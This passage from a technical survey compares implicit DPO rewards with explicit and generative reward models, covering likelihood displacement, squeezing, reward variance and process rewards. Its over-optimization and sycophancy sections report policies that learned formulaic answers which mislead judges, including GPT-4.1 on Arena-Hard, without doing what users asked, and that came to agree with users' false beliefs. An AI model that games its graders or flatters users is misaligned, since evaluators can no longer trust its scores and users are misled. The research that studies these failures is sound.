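The chosen refusals lost a lot of probability even after filtering, yet the models refused more often, so the probability must have gone mainly to other refusals. A falling chosen log-probability is a poor warning sign by itself, and a developer needs to check which responses gained probability.

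The filter tends to remove pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. Where a judge can label responses this clearly, dropping such pairs might work about as well as computing CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Razin, Malladi and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common, and point out that DPO has often improved models' ability to follow instructions.

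### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the falling probability of chosen responses to what they call the squeezing effect, which comes from the softmax. Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.099 and 0.001, and a gradient step on the token scores pushes the last one down. Each of the other scores rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the most likely token's score rises most. After normalization, the log-probabilities change in proportion to +0.16, −0.34, −0.44 and −1.54. The two middle tokens become less likely even though neither was rejected. If the step had pushed down the token with probability 0.7, the other three would all have become more likely.

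In DPO, this effect cancels at the first token where the two responses differ, because pushing the chosen token up has the opposite side effects to pushing the rejected token down. The effect can arise at later positions, where the rejected response has its own context and DPO only pushes its tokens down. It can then spread to the chosen response if the two responses have similar hidden representations.

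*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The weight $g$ often doesn't shrink enough to suppress their gradients. It starts at 0.5 even for pairs with an easy negative and, with $\beta = 0.1$, falls to 0.05 only after the log-odds have moved by about 29.

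Some papers, such as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same effect. Separating them is more useful because displacement is an observation and squeezing is one possible cause of it. They also differ in where the probability should go. In the "No" over "Never" experiment, squeezing alone would favor "No", the most likely token, so the rise of "Yes" requires the change in the hidden representation.

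### DPO variants as different reward formulas

Many DPO variants still compare log-probabilities but change the formula for the implicit reward. The learning dynamics help predict what each change can do.

Dropping the reference model changes the weight $g$ of each pair but not the direction of its gradient, because the reference model's probabilities stay constant during training. Suppose the reference model favors the chosen response by 20 in log-odds and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO starts with $g = 0.5$, while a loss without the reference starts with $g = 0.12$ and so pushes an easy negative down much less. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 20, the loss without the reference starts with $g = 0.88$. A conditional method could use the reference on only some pairs, which would combine these weights but leave the direction of each pair's gradient unchanged. Neither change gives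 different words a shared parameter, which fits the earlier finding that implicit models without a reference are still less robust to rewording than explicit ones.

DPOP, one of the variants that Yuan and colleagues compare, behaves like DPO but adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model. This protects the chosen response, and its log-probability rose consistently in their experiments. But because the penalty applies only to the response labeled as chosen, the formula no longer defines a reward for an unlabeled response. The penalty also protects one particular wording, so it should do little for paraphrases.

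**Length normalization.** SimPO drops the reference and divides by the number of tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\ln\pi(y|x).$$

It also requires the chosen reward to exceed the rejected reward by a fixed target margin. In the earlier example with gradients of length 1 and 2, suppose the rejected response has twice as many tokens. Normalization halves its gradient relative to the chosen one, so the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to $1 - 0.6 = +0.4$ instead of $-0.2$. SimPO can therefore reduce displacement when the responses differ greatly in length, but it doesn't guarantee this. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the average log-probability per token still fell for both responses. Dividing by length also leaves the sign of every token coefficient unchanged, so it gives no reason to expect better transfer to new wording.

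**Token-level ratio matching.** Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, apply the Bradley-Terry model at each position, comparing the $t$-th token of the chosen response with the $t$-th token of the rejected one. In one version, the score of a token $z$ after a prefix $s$ is

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(z|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|s)} + \beta\ln Z(s).$$

The second term corrects for the two tokens following different prefixes, one of which may already be better. A small network on top of the final hidden layer estimates $\ln Z(s)$. Nguyen and colleagues stop this network's gradients from changing the backbone, and the first term still goes through the token's own row, so the method is less of a step towards an explicit reward model than it looks. In the basil example, it would rank "yellow" after "No" above "give" after "Yes", although neither word makes its answer good or bad. The token-level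 account therefore predicts that transfer to paraphrases will remain weak.

Nguyen and colleagues report better results on instruction following, helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization. Such overall scores can't separate the effects of wording from those of meaning. No known test does so for SimPO, DPOP, conditional use of the reference or token-level ratio matching.

### Labeling the policy's own responses

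The main practical remedy combines both types of reward model. A developer samples new responses from the policy, ranks them with an explicit reward model, runs DPO on the resulting pairs, and repeats. In the experiments described earlier, labeling with an explicit reward model produced better policies than labeling with an implicit one, and a round of this training worked better than a second pass over the original pairs.

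The token-level account offers a reason why DPO benefits from the policy's own samples. The explicit reward model generalizes to new wording, and DPO only has to learn from text that the policy already tends to write. A paraphrase that the policy often produces will eventually get its own label. The rejected responses are also likely under the policy, which should reduce squeezing. Ren and Sutherland likewise see their framework as helping to explain this benefit.

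But fresh samples and a separate labeler aren't enough. The refusal experiment used both, and the refusal rate still collapsed. Better labels wouldn't have solved the problem, since breaking ties at random instead of with PairRM led to similar results. Two samples from the same policy often say the same thing, and DPO then trains on small differences in wording. Taking the best and worst of many samples, as Swamy and colleagues did with 25 summaries, should produce more distinct pairs. If all 25 are refusals, though, the developer would do better to skip the prompt.

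The refusal experiment ran only one round, and repeating the procedure could correct some of the damage. In a second round, the compliant answers that had gained probability would appear among the samples, and the judge would reject them. At Llama's final refusal rate of 33.4%, up to 44% of new pairs would contain one refusal and one compliant answer, the kind of pair the filter tended to keep. This would be an inefficient way to repair a model, and it fails for bad responses that are too rare to be sampled or that the labeler mistakes for good ones.

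### Which predictions have researchers confirmed?

| Prediction | Status |
|---|---|
| DPO often moves the odds between paraphrased responses in the wrong direction | Confirmed for prepared responses; untested for text the policy writes |
| The chosen response can lose probability while the loss falls | Confirmed |
| Pairs with similar summed hidden representations cause the most displacement | Confirmed on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm |
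| Pairs with more shared words cause more displacement | Confirmed for short sentiment labels; not found in chat data |
| Removing the reference model leaves the weakness to rewording | Confirmed for one model with 8 billion parameters |
| Length normalization and token-level matching leave it too | Untested |
| Further rounds of sampling and labeling restore lost refusals | Untested |
| An explicit reward model trained on the same refusal pairs would still rank refusals above compliance | Untested |

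## What does this predict for reinforcement learning from a learned reward?

When a policy's responses resemble the preference data, the policy should learn faster from an explicit reward model than from an implicit one, because explicit models rank such responses more accurately and by wider margins. On unfamiliar subjects, it could learn faster from the implicit model. The evidence for both predictions is indirect, since it comes mostly from measurements on fixed pairs of responses.

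### Why a correct ranking can teach slowly

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates several responses, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient step makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The size of this step depends on how far apart the rewards are, which the reward model's accuracy does not measure.

Suppose a policy writes only the two original basil answers, and a single trainable score $\theta$ gives the good one the probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$. The gradient of the average reward is

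$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}}).$$

At $p = 0.5$, rewards of 1 and 0 give a gradient of 0.25, while rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.005. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but with small steps and no KL penalty, the policy needs 50 times as many steps to learn from the second.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They use the reward variance, which is half the average squared margin between two responses sampled from the policy:

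$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

A language model trained by gradient flow needs time at least of order $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$ to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, where Var is the initial variance averaged over the training prompts. The same lower bound applies to the true reward. The bound holds because low variance makes the initial gradient small and also makes the higher derivatives small, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly. In the basil example, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0001, so the bound grows about 14-fold.

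Reward variance also depends on the policy. If the policy produces the good answer once in a thousand attempts, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001 and learning is slow even with rewards of 1 and 0. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and poorly for another. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove this for policies with a separate parameter for each response. For such policies, they also construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning arbitrarily slow, and a highly inaccurate one that makes learning fast because it gives one good response a much higher reward than all others.

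Accuracy still determines whether increasing the learned reward also increases the true reward. In best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the rewards matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Some training methods compensate for small margins. GRPO, a policy gradient method, subtracts the prompt's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. In the basil example, rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 then give the same training signal as 1 and 0. But this enlarges noise along with real differences, and it can't help when every sampled response gets the same reward.

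### Testing variance against accuracy

Razin, Wang and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five explicit reward models on preferences that followed ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed its rewards together. The researchers put all rewards on the same scale before measuring the variance:

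| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True ranking, squeezed rewards | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, the policy improved faster when trained on a learned reward than on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards leveled off sooner and could turn into losses.

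After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlations are partly due to including the squeezed model, which has perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so only the squeezed model helps distinguish their effects.

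High variance doesn't help if the reward model is wrong. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

### How the margins of the two types compare

Razin and colleagues measured the margins of their matched explicit and implicit reward models. A wide margin speeds up training in the wrong direction as well as the right one, so the table also gives a rough net margin, the margin times $(2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$. This formula holds if correct and incorrect rankings have equally wide margins on average.

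| Training data | Test data | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Explicit net | Implicit net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 1.014 | 0.813 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.976 | 0.763 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.807 | 0.726 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 1.602 | 1.377 | 1.51 | 1.30 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 1.667 | 1.035 | 1.63 | 0.03 |
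| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.755 | 0.604 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The explicit models have wider margins in every row, but after chat training the difference in margins alone would have a modest effect. If the margins between two samples from a policy had the same ratio as in the first row, the policy in the basil example would need about 25% more steps with the implicit reward. Differences in accuracy matter more, because they double the explicit models' net advantage on chat and reworded chat and reverse it on mathematics and code, where the implicit models' net margin is 1.6 times that of the explicit models.

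The measured margins may not carry over to training. The pairs came from preference datasets and rewrites, while reward variance depends on how rewards differ between responses from the same policy, which are often more alike. Dividing by the standard deviation of all rewards on a test set can also make a margin look small when rewards differ mainly between prompts. Implicit rewards contain an offset for each prompt and tend to vary more for longer responses, so this normalization could explain some of their narrower margins. GRPO would remove that part of the difference because it rescales rewards within each prompt.

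### How optimization amplifies a small bias

A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, but reinforcement learning then shifts the policy toward whatever gets a high reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights responses by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so responses that were rare in the preference data can become common, even though the reward model has had little training on them.

The Skywork data justify a reward bonus of about 0.18 for jargon, which is too small to decide most comparisons but can still lead a policy to use jargon in most of its responses. Suppose 10% of a policy's responses contain jargon and the rest of the reward is unrelated to it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus multiplies the odds of jargon by $e^{1.8} \approx 6$, which raises its share to 40%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the share rises to 80% instead.

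Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition for this. Let $g(x,y)$ measure some trait of a response, such as jargon or agreement with a user's false belief. The ideal policy changes the average of the trait by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

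The trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward. When optimization is weak, the trait's frequency changes by about $\text{Cov}(g, r)/\beta$, so the trait becomes more common if responses that have it get a higher reward on average. For best-of-N, the change is $N\,\text{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the policy's responses whose reward is no higher than that of the given response.

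Stronger optimization can make a trait more common even when weaker optimization makes it rarer. Suppose responses without the trait get a reward of 0, while those with it get −0.1 in 99% of cases and 5 in the other 1%. The trait lowers the average reward, and with $\beta = 10$ it becomes slightly rarer. But under the stronger optimization of $\beta = 1$, the rare high rewards dominate, and the odds of the trait more than double. A test on typical responses would miss these rare rewards.

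Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy and found that reward models often gave a higher average reward to responses that agreed with a false belief than to responses that corrected it. Optimizing these rewards changed the policy's behavior in every configuration they tried. A policy that almost never agrees with the false belief changes little under moderate optimization, because the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the initial share of agreeing responses.

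The two parameterizations should give a policy different biases to amplify. A policy trained on explicit rewards could express a favored quality, such as jargon, in many words, while one trained on implicit rewards would probably overuse specific phrases. No one seems to have compared the text that the two kinds of policy produce.

The derivation of DPO gives the best policy for an implicit reward. If reinforcement learning uses the same reference model and the same $\beta$, that policy is $\pi_\phi$, the language model that defines the reward, so the extra training would at best return the DPO policy. Halving the KL penalty makes the best policy proportional to $\pi_\phi^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which exaggerates every change DPO made. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest log-ratio. These could be nonsense, since the raw log-ratio of Llama's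 and Gemma's probabilities was largest for tokens that neither model would produce.

### Over-optimization in practice

In over-optimization, the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this with language models that grade responses from 0 to 9. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold" judge, grading the training data for smaller Qwen3 judges and later evaluating the policies. Some of the small judges graded immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

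After fine-tuning, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on fixed responses, but they produced very different policies. The gold judge's grades became very high with reasoning judges, but began to fall with non-reasoning judges even as the training reward kept rising. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a policy with better grades than a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did.

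However, the policies had achieved these high grades with a formulaic kind of response that misled the judges without doing what the user asked. These responses also misled GPT-4.1, the default judge of the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning judges had prevented the usual decline in the gold judge's grades, but the policy had over-optimized the gold judge too.

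The reasoning judges also differed from the others in that they learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, which Liu, Yu and colleagues found essential to the judges' success. Giving the other judges rubrics from the gold judge did not have the same effect. Longer reasoning led to policies that received better grades.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because both kinds of judge compute the reward from the probabilities of the ten possible grades, and neither is an implicit reward model. The experiments by Razin, Wang and colleagues varied the training data and the spacing of rewards but didn't include implicit models. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also studied generative judges and found that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers is a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit it. Exploitation depends on how often the policy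 produces a flaw and how often the judge accepts that flaw. A reward model's type could affect either factor, so comparing accuracies wouldn't be enough to predict over-optimization.

### Implicit rewards as step-by-step signals

When a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, the resulting reward shows whether the solution was right but not which step went wrong. Process rewards, which score each step, could speed up learning, but labeling individual steps is expensive. An implicit reward seems to provide process rewards without these labels, because it is a sum with one term per token.

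Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains only the sum of these rewards over a complete response, while reinforcement learning uses the separate terms. If a two-step solution should have a total of 2, rewards of 1 and 1, 3 and −1, or −1 and 3 fit equally well. A finite dataset leaves the split largely undetermined, so the terms may reflect formatting or other cues that merely accompany correct answers.

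Their fix trains the reward model on every prefix, meaning the response up to some token. Let $V_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ terms, and $\bar{v}_t = V_t/t$ their average. If the final answer is correct, the loss at each prefix is $-\ln\sigma(\bar{v}_t - m)$. If it is wrong, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(-\bar{v}_t - m)$. The margin $m$ pushes the averages for correct and wrong responses further apart.

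When every prefix is labeled with the final outcome, the labels reflect the chance of eventual success from that prefix, not whether each step is correct. If seven of ten continuations from a prefix succeed, it receives seven positive labels and three negative ones, and without the margin the best-fitting probability is 0.7. A good early step does get a negative label when a later mistake causes failure, but the fitted probability also reflects the continuations that succeed.

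Gao and colleagues tested the method on four base models. The first two result columns show how well the rewards locate the first error in ProcessBench solutions. They report F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms. The other columns show the average accuracy of policies trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. All figures are in percent.

| Base model | Error location, DPO rewards | Error location, prefix training | Policy, answer checker only | Policy, with DPO rewards | Policy, with prefix-trained rewards |
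|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

Adding ordinary DPO rewards made two of the four policies worse than training with the answer checker alone. Prefix training improved on DPO rewards throughout, though the policy gains were tiny for the Llama 1B model. With the 8B model, prefix training made little difference when choosing among complete solutions in the same format as the training data. Its larger gains on ProcessBench, which uses a different format, suggest that ordinary implicit rewards partly reflected the format of the training solutions.

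The repair changes what the log-ratio is trained to represent, but not the formula, so the weakness to unfamiliar wording should remain. There is also a smaller mismatch, because training constrains the average $V_t/t$ while the step signal is the change in $V_t$. If the first ten tokens contribute a total of 5 and the next adds 0.1, the step signal is positive even though the average falls from 0.50 to 0.46.

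The step signals also give little guidance on which token to choose. Gao and colleagues completed one solution from each of 2,500 possible next tokens and found a correlation of only 0.02 between a token's signal and the solution's correctness. This weakness is partly expected, since one token rarely decides the outcome and a single completion is a noisy measure. The accumulated prefix score predicted correctness better, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing.

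The reward model also has to be updated as the policy improves, because a prefix's chance of success changes. Just continuing to train it on new solutions made its accuracy collapse towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. This happened because the training data was imbalanced, as easy prompts produce almost only correct solutions. Giving more weight to the rarer outcome and adjusting for each prompt's difficulty stabilized training. For the smallest Qwen model, this balancing raised policy accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7% when training also updated likely tokens the policy didn't sample.

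### Generative judges, rewording and cost

In the chat experiments by Razin and colleagues, generative reward models that give a verdict without reasoning handled reworded responses about as well as explicit reward models did. It is unclear whether reasoning before the verdict makes generative models more robust.

The RMGAP benchmark tests a different kind of rewording. Zhou and Li phrased each user request in three ways and measured how often a reward model ranked the same four responses identically for all three. The most accurate explicit model did so in 58.0% of cases, and the two DPO models did so in 55.9% and 58.8%. The DPO models were thus about as consistent, despite their low accuracy. This could happen if an implicit reward depends mainly on the response's tokens and only a little on the request.

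Generative models were less consistent. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered "YES" or "NO" gave the same ranking in 34.6% of cases. A 235-billion-parameter model did so in 40.0% of cases when it graded responses one at a time, and in 16.3% when it ranked all four together. The joint rankings were still nearly as accurate as those of the best explicit model. Zhou and Li attribute the inconsistency of joint rankings to small changes in the prompt. But they also shuffled the responses before each joint ranking, so sensitivity to order could be part of the cause. They didn't compare judges that reason with judges that don't.

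A reasoning judge takes more compute than an explicit reward model because it has to write a text for every response the policy samples, while the reward model only has to read each response once. In the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the judge could write up to 4,096 tokens about a response of at most 2,048. Serving the judges took 32 Nvidia A100 chips, as many as training the policy. A full run lasted about 120 hours, so judging alone used about 3,840 chip-hours.

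| Reward type | Expected strengths | Known failures | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Handles new wording better; wider margins; cheap to run | Can reward general style traits, which optimization amplifies; less accurate on mathematics and code after chat training | Strong for ranking; indirect for the comparison with implicit rewards in reinforcement learning |
| Implicit, for whole responses | More accurate on mathematics and code after chat training | Relies on particular tokens; with the same penalty and reference model, the best policy is the DPO policy | Strong for reworded responses; proved for the best policy; little evidence on over-optimization |
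| Implicit, split into steps | Needs no step labels | Training barely constrains the split; rewards transfer poorly to new formats | Moderate; one set of experiments on four models |
| Implicit, trained on prefixes | Locates errors better; somewhat better policies | Signals for single tokens are weak; updating during training is unstable without balancing | Moderate; the same experiments |
| Generative, without reasoning | Handles reworded responses about as well as explicit models | Inconsistent when users reword requests; policies over-optimize it easily | Moderate; separate studies with different models |
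| Generative, with reasoning | Policies get much higher grades from a stronger judge | Policies can learn to mislead the stronger judge too; high cost | One controlled study of policy training; robustness to rewording unclear |
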